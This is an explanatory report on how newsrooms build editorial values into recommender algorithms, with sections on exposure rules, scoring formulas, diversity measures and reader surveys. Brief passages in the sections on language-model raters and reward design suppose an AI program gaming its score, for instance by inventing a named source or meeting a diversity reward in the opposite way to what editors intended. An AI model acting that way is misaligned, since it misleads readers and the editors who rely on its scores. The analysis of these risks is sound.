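A pinned story goes to every reader until an editor unpins it. Home page editors wanted a less rigid option, so the team built exposure boosting. A boosted story starts at the top of its module and moves down at a rate the editors set, until the bandit takes over its placement. For example, a story that drops one slot every two hours in a four-slot module is protected for eight hours, and nobody has to remember to remove it.

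Editors also worried that an unrestricted bandit would give some stories too little exposure. An exposure minimum guarantees each story a certain number of impressions before the bandit takes over. Yang says this guarantee made it possible to use algorithms in prominent places such as the features module.

Other rules depend on what each reader has done. "In Case You Missed It" left out anything the reader had opened in the past 30 days. Another filter removes stories a reader has seen several times without clicking, on the assumption that they don't interest her. Simply counting impressions worked badly for both frequent and occasional visitors. People who checked the page all day would see it keep changing and might run out of stories, while those who came once a week could keep finding the same ones.

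The team's solution, "smart refreshing", counts impressions that are close together as one and replaces a story after a set period even if the reader hasn't reached the impression limit. Suppose the limit is three impressions, which must be two hours apart to count separately. If a reader opens the page six times in an hour, that counts as one impression of one story, whereas without smart refreshing the reader would have reached the limit for two stories. Editors choose these intervals using judgement and A/B tests.

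The assumption about interest is weaker for some kinds of news. A reader may skip a story headed "Bridge closed until Monday" because the headline told her all she needed, so removing it does no harm. She may also skip reports of a famine because they upset her. If the filter removes those too, it hides news that editors think she should know about.

Journalists had already read their own stories, so the filters hid those stories from them on the home page. The journalists couldn't tell whether readers were seeing the stories. The team built a browser extension that lists every story eligible for each module and previews the versions under test. Editors also get automatic alerts when a story enters a pool or its headline changes, and a dashboard that shows how the stories are performing.

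### What an exposure minimum costs

Yang writes that higher minimums typically reduce overall engagement, and that the team sets them in consultation with the newsroom and through A/B tests. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a module gets 1,000,000 impressions, and editors guarantee 5,000 each to 20 stories that the bandit would otherwise rarely show. Readers click 2% of the guaranteed impressions and 4% of the rest.

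| Impressions | Number | Click-through rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Chosen by the bandit | 900,000 | 4% | 36,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3.8% | 38,000 |

Without the guaranteed minimum, the module would get 40,000 clicks, a rate of 4%, so the minimum reduces clicks by 5%. Doubling it to 10,000 impressions per story would double the loss and lower the rate to 3.6%.

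The bandit would have incurred some of this loss anyway, since it has to explore new stories. With about 580 impressions each, the gap between a story with a 2% click rate and one with a 4% click rate is two standard errors. The first several hundred guaranteed impressions therefore also serve as exploration, and the other 4,400 or so are there to give the story an audience.

Whether that audience is worth the lost clicks depends on the story. The guaranteed impressions produce 2,000 clicks where the bandit's choices would have produced 4,000, so each click on a guaranteed story displaces two clicks on other stories. An editor might accept that loss for an investigation into hospital deaths but not for a travel column, yet a uniform minimum applies to both. And 5,000 impressions at a 2% click rate bring only about 100 clicks, so an editor who thinks every reader should see the investigation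 needs to pin it.

### Limits and rewards

The newsroom could try to get the same result by changing the reward to give extra credit for clicks on the 20 stories. If each of those clicks counts as 1.9, a showing earns 0.038 on average, less than the 0.040 from the others, and a bandit that treats all readers alike will still rarely show the 20 stories. Raising the credit to 2.1 brings the average to 0.042, and the bandit will then show little else. On a real site, differences between readers would make the change more gradual. Still, the editors would have to find the right credit by trial and error, while the minimum lets them state how much exposure they want.

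Limits are also easy to check. An editor can look up whether a story got its 5,000 impressions, but she can't easily tell from the page whether the program weighted importance properly.

The bandit still optimises for clicks within the editors' limits. Anne Bauer, a data science director at the Times, conceded in an interview, Data Science Salon's *Using machine learning for content recommendations*, that a contextual bandit will ultimately focus on improving click-through rate. Her answer was to choose a suitable pool of content and algorithm for each place on the site. This helps to keep recipes out of the politics module. But if two political stories have both had their minimum exposure, and no other rule or importance score applies, the bandit will favour the one with more clicks, even if the other matters much more.

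A changed reward would affect that choice too, but somebody has to put a number on what matters. The Times does this for its paywall, where the goals are easier to count. NYT Open (2026), the company's engineering blog, carries an account by Rohit Supekar of the software that decides whether a visitor can read an article. For a registered reader, it can let her in or ask her to subscribe. It predicts how each action $a$ would affect each goal, such as subscriptions and engagement, and picks the action with the highest weighted total:

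$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i \delta_i\, f_i(X, a)$$

Here $f_i$ is the prediction for goal $i$, $X$ is the information available at that moment, and the weights $\delta_i$ add up to 1. The predictions come from a permanent experiment that assigns actions at random, so this isn't a bandit, but it requires the same choice of objective.

Managers set a target, such as how often the paywall should appear over a day, and software searches, as often as daily, for weights that would have met the target on recent data. A newsroom could similarly set a target of giving a tenth of a module's impressions to the stories its editors rank highest, and have software find the weight on importance that meets it. The editors wouldn't have to guess whether that weight should be 1.9 or 2.1, but they would still have to decide which stories are important and why a tenth is the right share.

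Wiggins's team at the Times works on the business side, separately from the newsroom, and focuses on subscriptions, retention and helping readers find stories. Longer-term rewards are no easier there than they were at MSN. Wiggins pointed out that by the time the company learns who stayed for six months, readers' behaviour and the product may have changed.

### The results the company reports

Yang reports that automating the features module cut editors' daily updates to it by a third. It also gave stories with a longer shelf life more time on the home page, which raised overall engagement, and it helped Wirecutter and Cooking, two of the company's other services. These are the company's own claims, and Yang doesn't quantify the rise in engagement.

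In her talk, Coenen said her team had compared bandits with the editors' selections and with random choice from the same pools. She called the gains in clicks "pretty impressive". The bandits showed older articles than the editors would have, and she thought this was partly why they did well.

This could be good for readers who visit once a week, who may appreciate a good essay from last Tuesday that an editor would have replaced by Wednesday morning. But an article can also keep attracting clicks for a week because it promises better sleep. As at Yahoo, the rise in clicks doesn't show which kind of article gained, and neither Yang nor Coenen reports comparing the articles. Saving editors work is more clearly a benefit, since it doesn't depend on what engagement means.

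### Rules in other newsrooms

Rules like the Times's appear to be common. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations in Europe and North America, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*, but not The New York Times. The interviews lasted 22 to 56 minutes. One researcher labelled the transcripts by theme, and a second did the same independently and agreed with 84% of the labels before they discussed their differences.

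Twelve of the 15 participants brought up business rules, although none of the study's listed interview questions mentions them. One organisation, for example, had controls for weather stories, which soon go out of date. Even the two news aggregators in the sample, where editors play a smaller part, had rules based on their organisations' values. Kareem and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and other participants, so 12 out of 15 isn't a reliable estimate for the industry. But software companies now sell such controls ready-made. Arc XP (2026), a supplier that grew out of *The Washington Post*, announced a home page product in September that lets editors "pin, boost, or bury" any story.

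The interviews also show several ways rules fail. One organisation doesn't want to suggest politics programmes to people because they liked a similar one, since that might promote a political leaning. Its rule removes political titles from "if you liked" lists, but different teams had written similar rules in different ways for different recommenders. If the policy changes, someone has to find and rewrite every version.

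A rule may also not exist until something has gone wrong. At another organisation, the recommender linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to something about Holocaust Memorial Day. The software matches articles with similar content, as designed, but editors objected that the link might be inappropriate. It isn't obvious what rule would prevent this. Banning every link between stories about Jewish people and stories about the Holocaust would remove some appropriate ones, and an editor can judge whether a link is appropriate much more easily than she can write a filter to do so.

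Other rules work as written but still give poor results. A "most read" list that counts the past 24 hours can still show yesterday's biggest story at four in the afternoon. Some instructions never take effect. One participant had built a dashboard they could use to prove to colleagues that "we are not doing what you asked". Kareem and colleagues recommend that organisations track when each rule is triggered, which would help them catch instructions that aren't taking effect.

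The rules didn't solve the problem of choosing a reward either. The participant who described the duplicate rules said their team's biggest difficulty was that it wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform but could optimise and measure only fairly short-term results, such as clicks and plays. The study didn't interview editors or readers, so it can't show how well the rules work for them.

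News sites may soon rely more on editors' rules. In Digiday's *Bold Call* (2026), Mike Dyer, chief product officer of *The Washington Post*, predicts that editors' judgement will act as "a critical filter" on what personalisation selects, rather than organise the site. At the Times in 2024, editors still arranged about half of the home page without algorithms. If they only filtered what an algorithm had selected, the quality of the page would depend much more on what the algorithm was rewarded for.

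### An email that may not go out

Chitrapu's *How NYT Wirecutter shipped a personalized newsletter in 4 weeks* describes Wirecutter For You, a weekly email from the Times's product review service. An editor writes the introduction, and an algorithm picks articles for each reader from a pool that editors have approved. The pool is small enough for editors to recognise every recommendation. The team removes sensitive categories and outdated articles before the algorithm makes its selection. If the system can't confidently put together a strong selection for a reader, she gets no email that week.

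A program rewarded only for clicks would never learn to hold back a dull email, because the email might get a click and sending nothing certainly gets none. The restraint has to come from a rule or from a penalty in the reward. Suppose a weak selection brings 0.05 clicks on average but raises the chance that the reader unsubscribes from 0.2% to 0.3%, and a reader who leaves would otherwise have clicked 100 more times. The expected loss is 0.1 clicks, so it would be better not to send the email. But to detect that rise in cancellations at two standard errors, the team would need to send about 20,000 emails of each kind, many of them dull. The rule starts protecting readers in the first week, provided the system can recognise a weak selection.

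The team also chose to optimise for the quality of readers' visits instead of click-through rate, and it kept a holdout group. The holdout group lets the team check whether the new email draws readers away from Wirecutter's existing newsletters, which the new email's open and click rates alone wouldn't show. Chitrapu reports no sign of that so far.

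## Aftenposten and Het Financieele Dagblad: editorial values in the score and in the test

An exposure minimum like the one at the Times guarantees a story an audience without scoring its worth. Journalists at Norway's Aftenposten do score each story, and the score affects where the story appears on the front page. Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch financial newspaper, has tested a score that favours newer stories. Both systems predict readers' tastes from past clicks and rank stories using a formula whose weights people chose. Neither uses reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learning program could include the same scores in its reward.

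### How Aftenposten ranks a story

Aftenposten's editors place the first four stories on the front page by hand, and three or four more further down. Software fills up to 90% of the remaining positions from a pool that editors have chosen. Holzleitner and colleagues explain that it gives every story in the pool three scores from 0 to 100. Popularity ($p$) counts recent clicks. Recency ($r$) combines the time of publication with a news value that journalists set when they publish the story. Performance ($c$) reflects the story's click-through rate on the front page so far. The ranking score is

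$$0.50\,p + 0.25\,r + 0.25\,c$$

In late 2023 the newspaper tested a fourth score, $m$, for how well a story suits a particular subscriber. A program predicts it from the past 21 days of subscribers' clicks, on the principle that people who clicked the same stories before will probably do so again. The new formula is

$$0.40\,p + 0.20\,r + 0.20\,c + 0.20\,m$$

The table applies both formulas to two invented stories, for a subscriber who cares about schools and not about football.

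| Story | Popularity | Recency | Performance | Personal relevance | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football final | 90 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 68 |
| School funding | 60 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 65 | 70 |

The order reverses because the new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the personal score. The football story's 15-point lead shrinks to 12, so a personal score more than 60 points higher is enough to put the other story ahead. For a subscriber with the opposite tastes, football would lead by 82 to 56.

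In this example the story with the higher recency score wins, but recency now has a weight of 20%, down from 25%, and the journalists' news value is only one part of it. The other three scores all come from clicks, and their combined weight rose from 75% to 80%.

The news value had limited effect even under the old formula. If journalists had rated the school story so highly that its recency score reached 100, its total would have risen only to 70, still well behind the football final. An editor who wanted the school story on top would have had to put it there by hand. To train a program on the news value, a developer would also need to separate it from the time of publication, since a trivial story from five minutes ago and an important one from this morning can get the same recency score.

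### More clicks, or fewer stories seen?

Aftenposten compared the two formulas for 34 days from 30 November 2023, on about 58,000 subscribers who used the mobile version. Holzleitner and colleagues left out the stories that editors had placed by hand and the few that nobody clicked.

| Measure | Old formula | With personal relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | about 336,000 | about 339,000 |
| Impressions | about 641,000 | about 563,000 |
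| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Clicks abandoned almost at once | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Average time on a story | 103 seconds | 105 seconds |

The click-through rate rose by 14.6%, mostly because impressions fell by 12%. Clicks rose by only about 1%, so the higher rate doesn't show a large gain in interest. If subscribers had made the same number of clicks as before, the rate would still have reached 59.7%.

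Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that subscribers found what they wanted with less scrolling. Several results fit this. Subscribers clicked slightly more and didn't abandon stories more often. The fall in impressions was also largest, from about 5.5 a day to 4.5, among the most active subscribers, who have the most past clicks for the program to learn from.

But the same figures could mean that people gave up on the feed sooner. A subscriber might click the two stories that suit her, see more of the same underneath and close the app. She would then miss headlines about a train strike or an election abroad, which she would never have clicked but might have been glad to read. By the study's own definition, more impressions mean that users explored more of the content, so a 12% rise could also have counted as a success.

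Holzleitner and colleagues don't report where on the page the clicked stories appeared or how often each subscriber visited, both of which would help in interpreting the test. If the clicks moved up the page, the program was probably saving people effort. Subscribers who had grown bored with the feed should have opened it less often. The researchers say that measuring cancelled subscriptions would take much longer than the test lasted. Aftenposten kept the new formula afterwards.

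### Variety for the group and for each reader

The test also measured journalistic values, which is unusual. To measure diversity, Holzleitner and colleagues used the Gini index, which is 0 if every section of the newspaper gets the same number of clicks and approaches 1 if a single section gets them all. The index fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for impressions and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks. They expect this to make readers better informed in the long term.

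The index covers all subscribers together, so it can improve while each person reads more narrowly. Suppose four readers each give 70% of their clicks to world news and 10% to each of three other sections. The index is 0.45. A program then sends each reader to a different section and nowhere else. The four sections now get equal numbers of clicks and the index falls to 0, but each reader now reads one section instead of four.

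Coverage has the same weakness, because a story counts as clicked if one subscriber in 28,000 opens it. On an average day, subscribers with the old formula clicked 128 of the 142 stories that appeared, and those with the new one clicked 229 of 245. More stories found some audience, which is good for their writers.

The first of two studies at FD shows how much the coverage of recommendations can differ between one reader and all readers together. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) compared the editors' five highlighted articles with the top five that a program recommended to each of 115 readers. The editors' selections covered 30% of the about 70 articles FD published a day. The recommendations covered 77% across all 115 readers, but only 12% for any one reader.

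Popularity bias, the tendency to show everyone the stories that are already popular, also fell at Aftenposten. The average number of impressions per story shown dropped by 16%, from 421 to 353, but mostly because there were fewer impressions overall. With as many impressions as the control group, the drop would have been about 4.5%. The better evidence is that the most popular fifth of stories received 84.0% of a subscriber's clicks instead of 87.6%. This share is calculated for each subscriber and doesn't depend on how far they scroll.

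### Favouring newer stories at FD

In their second study, Lu and colleagues changed the ranking to promote an editorial value. Interviews and meetings between FD's journalists, developers and data scientists had produced two values that seemed important and feasible, fresh news and surprise. The researchers tested freshness, partly because it carried little risk. Freshness is also easy to compute because it depends only on a story's age, whereas diversity depends on the rest of the list, and computing it for every visitor would have slowed the page.

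The test ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019 with 1,108 long-standing readers who had agreed to take part. Half the ranking score came from the model's confidence that the reader would click, and the other half from

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+\log(1+h)}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours between the start of the test and the story's publication. A control group got the usual ranking.

Readers in the test group got fresher lists, which were also slightly more varied and less like what they had read before. The researchers measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the stories a reader clicked were near the top of her list. The score fell in two of the three places where recommendations appeared, from 0.547 to 0.534 and from 0.498 to 0.474, and rose in the third, from 0.537 to 0.557. None of the differences was statistically significant. Lu and colleagues conclude that a newsroom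 can build in an editorial value without losing accuracy.

"Without a measurable loss" would be safer, because a test with about 550 readers in each group could easily miss a drop of a few per cent, and FD was testing other changes to the page at the same time. The accuracy score also measures the order of the clicked stories, not the number of clicks.

The formula may have made a loss hard to detect, because the boost for newer stories fades as the test goes on. With natural logarithms, a story published 24 hours into the test scores 0.763, and one published a day later scores 0.796. The newer story ranks first unless the model's confidence score for the older one is at least 0.033 higher. By the last day, a one-day difference in age adds only 0.0025, which almost any difference in confidence would outweigh. Measuring age from the present instead would keep the boost constant.

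Freshness is also an easy test of whether editorial values and clicks conflict, because readers like new stories too. An investigation that few people want to open would be a harder test.

### A diversity measure from democratic theory

If variety is measured by counting sections, a page with sport, culture and politics counts as varied even if all the political stories are about one party. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) bases its measures on what news is supposed to do in a democracy. It refines five measures from an earlier paper, *Recommenders with a mission* (2020). Each compares the stories a reader gets with a reference, such as everything available that day or what other readers got.

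One of the five, Representation, compares political viewpoints on the page with those in the whole pool. If $P$ is the pool's mix of, say, party mentions and $Q$ is the page's mix, the distance between them is

$$D = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

$H$ measures how evenly a mix is spread. $D$, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

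The measure also weights stories by position, because people are less likely to see those lower down. The first story counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Suppose a pool mentions the Greens and one other party equally often, and a page has two stories about each, so that a plain count would show perfect balance. If both stories about the Greens come first, the Greens get 72% of the weight and $D$ is 0.19. If they come first and last instead, the Greens get 60% and $D$ is 0.09.

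The measure doesn't determine which distance is best. Vrijenhoek and colleagues take four models of democracy from the legal scholar Natali Helberger. Under the participatory model, the page should reflect the mix of viewpoints in the pool. Under the deliberative model, each viewpoint should get equal space, and under the critical model, viewpoints underrepresented in the pool should get extra space. The liberal model, which centres on personal autonomy, sets no target. An editor therefore has to choose a model before she can tell a good score from a bad one. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the same measures, likewise cautions that no score is inherently good or bad.

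This causes trouble if someone uses the score as a reward. A newsroom that followed the critical model might reward a program for a high $D$. Suppose one party has 80% of the mentions in the pool and a smaller party has 20%. A page that gives the smaller party 57% and a page that leaves it out both have a $D$ of 0.33. The program could therefore earn the full reward by doing the opposite of what the newsroom wanted, and it would do so if readers clicked more on the big party.

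A safer reward would penalise distance from a target that editors had written down. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender built around such targets, such as a set mix of political parties or of positive and negative stories. The recommender got the best results on almost all the RADio measures in the paper's experiments, so developers can steer towards these measures quite precisely.

Precision is only useful if the labels are right. For the Alternative Voices measure, Vrijenhoek and colleagues needed to identify people from minorities. Their software counted anyone named in an article as a minority voice if they had no Wikipedia page. This rule would include a bank's press officer who has no page and miss a well-known Sami politician who has one. The researchers call the software an imperfect approximation, and they had no correct labels to check it against.

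Fragmentation, another of the measures, could help interpret Aftenposten's result. It compares the news events in different readers' recommendations, so it would show how much the day's news still overlapped between subscribers once the number of stories on display rose from 142 to 245.

### Ratings for every story at Swedish Radio

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public broadcaster, relies on editors' ratings much more heavily than Aftenposten does. Olle Zachrison, then its head of digital news development, described the system in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020). Before a news clip goes out, an editor rates it in three ways:

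- its importance, as light, standard, large or extraordinary
- how far it meets public service values, such as reporting from the scene, covering neglected places and including the people affected
- how long it will stay relevant

Software turns the ratings into points, which start to fall at once. In Zachrison's example, a significant story starts with 25 points and drops below a new, average story within a couple of hours. If, for illustration, points halved every three hours, the first story would have 15.7 after two hours, and a new story with 16 would rank above it. As he describes it, the ranking does not use clicks. In September 2020 the broadcaster's 26 local newsrooms began to let the software order their stories.

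This shows that ratings can be plentiful enough for a program to learn from. An editor can rate a story once, and the rating applies every time a reader sees it. At two minutes each, 300 ratings would take ten hours in total across all the newsrooms. The ratings are also available before anyone reads the story.

If the reward is the rating alone, though, there is nothing to learn, because the rating is known in advance and ordinary sorting can put the highest-rated story first. Learning becomes useful when the reward combines the rating with readers' responses, as click-times-value does.

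That combination works only if the ratings differ. If every story has a value of 5, ranking by clicks times value gives the same order as ranking by clicks. Zachrison reports that in the first months local desks rated most stories "standard", and that getting them to use the whole scale was harder than expected.

There is little evidence on how listeners responded. Autentika, a software company, writes on its blog that stories with the public service values get 28% more engagement. That doesn't show that the values caused the difference, because editors may see more of them in stories that would have done well anyway.

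### What the ratings did to reporters

The ratings changed the journalism as well as the order of the stories. Zachrison says that reporters got out of the office more often and that editors began to ask what would raise a story from "standard" to "large". *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), by an ethnographer who followed the project from 2018 to 2023, similarly reports that journalists did less work at their desks and used sound creatively to convey a place and their presence in it. The study concludes that the main effects on the organisation came from the rating categories and the constant auditing they made possible, not from the automatic sorting. An earlier paper, *Managing Public Service*, found that managers used the project to collect data on journalists' work.

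The same process led the *Daily Star* to write for MSN's feed, but here the managers wanted the change. A reporter who visits a village to earn a higher rating still does the reporting that the rating is meant to reward. The ratings would be misleading if she could earn the points without it, say by recording her introduction beside a busy road, but neither Zachrison nor the study's abstract describes anyone cheating. The checklist also gives credit for conveying strong emotions, which takes some effort in a report on pension rules.

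Local desks also rate their own stories, so they have a reason to be generous. The large number of "standard" ratings suggests that they weren't in 2020, but that could change if managers judged a newsroom by its average score. Holzleitner and colleagues warn that news organisations need to monitor their data regularly so that journalists don't game the system for short-term gains.

### Language models as raters

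A language model could rate many more stories than an editor could. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tested the idea for the European Broadcasting Union, whose members exchange about 2,000 news stories a day. Eight models and 27 editors scored 30 articles from 0 to 5 on four criteria. The table gives the reliability of the editors' average score, which would be 1 if all the variation came from real differences between articles.

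| Criterion | Reliability of the editors' average |
|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 |
| Diversity (under-reported communities) | 0.791 |
| Forward-looking (constructive responses to problems) | 0.747 |

These figures overstate the reliability of a single editor's scores, because averaging many people's scores cancels out their differences. This matters because a newsroom usually has one editor on duty. If 15 editors contributed to each average, a standard formula gives a single editor a reliability of about 0.52 for in-depth analysis and 0.16 for forward-looking stories. One editor in the study gave average scores above 3 on most criteria, while another averaged 0.18 for diversity.

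The two best models, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, each picked four of the editors' top five articles. Mel and Noir put the overlap at 75%, but their published lists show four out of five. Three other models picked three, and the last three picked two. All eight beat the average of 0.8 matches expected from choosing at random, but 30 articles is a small sample for identifying the best model. It would also help to know how often a single editor matched the panel's top five, since a model only has to do as well as the person it would assist.

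The four criteria don't include accuracy. The instructions give a point for verifiable facts, which in practice means facts with a named source, but a model that reads only the article can't check whether the source was right.

Some criteria can also reward the same things that clicks do. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a system that suggests leads to reporters. A language model rates each lead for timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience. A feed that used controversy and general appeal as its reward might look a lot like one that used clicks.

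### Could someone game the scores?

The language models in the European test followed a checklist that gives an article one point for each feature. For in-depth analysis, the features include an expert identified by name and expertise, at least two named sources and essential details. A reporter who knew the list could gain up to two points by adding a professor's quotation to a thin story, whether the quotation improved the story or only made it longer.

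The risk is greater if a program writes the text. A human reporter usually has to phone the second source, but a program trained to raise the score could make one up, and the scoring model would be no more able to detect the invention than El and Zou's simulated readers were. *Judgment Call* (Chua, 2026) describes a news site, AlaskaNews.com, where AI agents already turn public documents into stories and publish most of them automatically. The main agent, by its own description, looks for signals such as decisions, deadlines, votes and spending. A press officer who knew that could write announcements that contain those signals.

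A program that only chooses among finished stories can't change their text, but it can still pick the ones that the model overrates, and among thousands of stories there will be many. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 stories deserve the top score for analysis. The model gives that score to 18 of them and mistakenly to 2% of the rest, which is about 40 stories. More than two-thirds of the top scores would then be wrong, even though the model judged about 98% of all the stories correctly.

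Editors can catch some of these mistakes. In the European system, they can see the reasons for each score and correct it, according to yepnews.eu's *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*. The broadcasters are testing the system to preselect stories for the site. *The Guardian* had its editors judge whole selections, so they could also notice repetition and gaps. For a tool that picks articles to illustrate a running story, 20 senior editors each reviewed at least 10 selections over two weeks, and data scientists used their comments to update the model, according to Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot*.

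If editors review only the stories a model selected, they will find the overrated ones but miss the good ones it scored at zero. They would also need to read a random sample of the rejected stories, for the same reason that a bandit has to explore.

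## Asking readers what they value

The scores at Aftenposten and Swedish Radio record what journalists think of a story. A news site could also ask readers which stories they value, and reward a program for showing those. The case for this is that people often click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection, so their answers may be a better guide than their behaviour.

### Impulse and judgement

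Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They compare a website to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The empty bowl doesn't show whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping the host would take them away.

In the model, a reader goes through items one at a time. Her impulsive side, "system 1", reacts first. If an item appeals to it, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Her considered judgement, "system 2", decides only when system 1 isn't interested. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as her real ones. The model has four main quantities:

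- $\bar v$, the average value of an item to system 2 while she still wants to be reading
- $W$, the value of what she would otherwise do in the time an item takes
- $q$, the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more
- $p$, the "moreishness" of the items, which is the chance that one makes system 1 carry on

A session has two phases. In the first, the reader gets something out of what she reads. This lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and she gains $\bar v - W$ from each. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook her. This lasts another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and she loses $W$ on each. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are therefore

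$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it won't if $S$ would be negative. The table gives invented figures for four versions of a news app, with $W$ set to 1.

| Version | $\bar v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
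| Better stories | 1.55 | 0.85 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Moreish stories | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Very moreish stories | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Better stories and moreish stories (ones that leave the reader wanting another) both lengthen the session by a third. Better stories also raise the reader's own valuation, but with moreish ones she reads more and gets a third of the value. An A/B test that measured only session length would score the two versions the same.

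If the developers keep making the stories more moreish, sessions continue to lengthen until $p$ reaches about 0.71, and then the reader quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why heavy users of a site sometimes leave it abruptly. It also limits what developers can learn from return visits. In the model, she keeps opening the app as long as she gains anything, so the fall from 2.5 to 0.8 wouldn't reduce her visits.

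Some moreishness can be good for readers, since gripping stories may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.5p$. The reader is then best off when $p$ is about 0.37, which leads her to read 5.6 items. Engagement peaks when $p$ is about 0.82, at which point she reads about 9.5 items and gains nothing.

Longer sessions can be worse even when readers feel no impulse to keep reading. Suppose a morning briefing is worth 4 to a reader, and she almost always wants nothing more after it. Her session is one item long and has a net value of 3, which is more than she gets from five items in the original app.

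The model shows what can go wrong, but none of its numbers come from real readers, so it can't show how often this happens.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want what an engagement-based ranking gives them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

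The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one. It is in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
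| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets than people would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Participants wanted its tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preference conflicted on political tweets. These differences in preference were small, though, and Twitter users who install a browser extension for a study may not be typical. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

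Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had answered yes, indifferent or no, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones the algorithm chose. But the re-ranking reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side, and hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

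A three-point answer produces many ties. If someone says yes to 14 tweets, the tie-breaking rule determines which four are dropped. Milli and colleagues broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties against hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not get more tweets from their own side. That rule added a value that readers had not been asked about. The re-ranking was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed. The algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for re-ranking, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that readers would have welcomed.

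A newer audit suggests that the type of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values each user professed. Users' professed values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted.

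Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, while replies matched them poorly, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting might explain the mismatch, but the data on users' own behaviour includes only 961 likes, reposts and replies, of which about 65 would be replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

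### Is a news site like a social feed?

The two differ most in the pool of items they can recommend. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on X at about 400 million a day, nearly all of them by users. The New York Times publishes about 250 stories a day, and journalists have worked on each one. A recommendation algorithm at the Times would have far less abusive content to choose from than X's does, so the size of the effect on hostility probably doesn't carry over to an edited site. A portal such as MSN is somewhere in between.

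The gap between what people click and what they want could well exist on news sites too, since it depends on the readers as well as on the pool of content. Editors could test for it using Milli and colleagues' method. They would mix the ten stories with the most predicted clicks and the ten they would have chosen themselves, then ask readers which they wanted to see.

### Turning answers into a reward

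A site can't ask every reader about every story, so developers survey a sample of readers about particular stories. They then train a model to predict the answers from information about the reader, the story and what the reader did with it. The model can then estimate an answer for every impression, and the recommender uses that estimate as all or part of its reward.

Christakopoulou and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, describe a reinforcement learning system in which one network predicts satisfaction and another learns which items to recommend, with predicted satisfaction as part of its reward. They tested it in live experiments on a large commercial platform and call the results promising. According to Google's page on the work, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, surveys can provide information that engagement data lacks.

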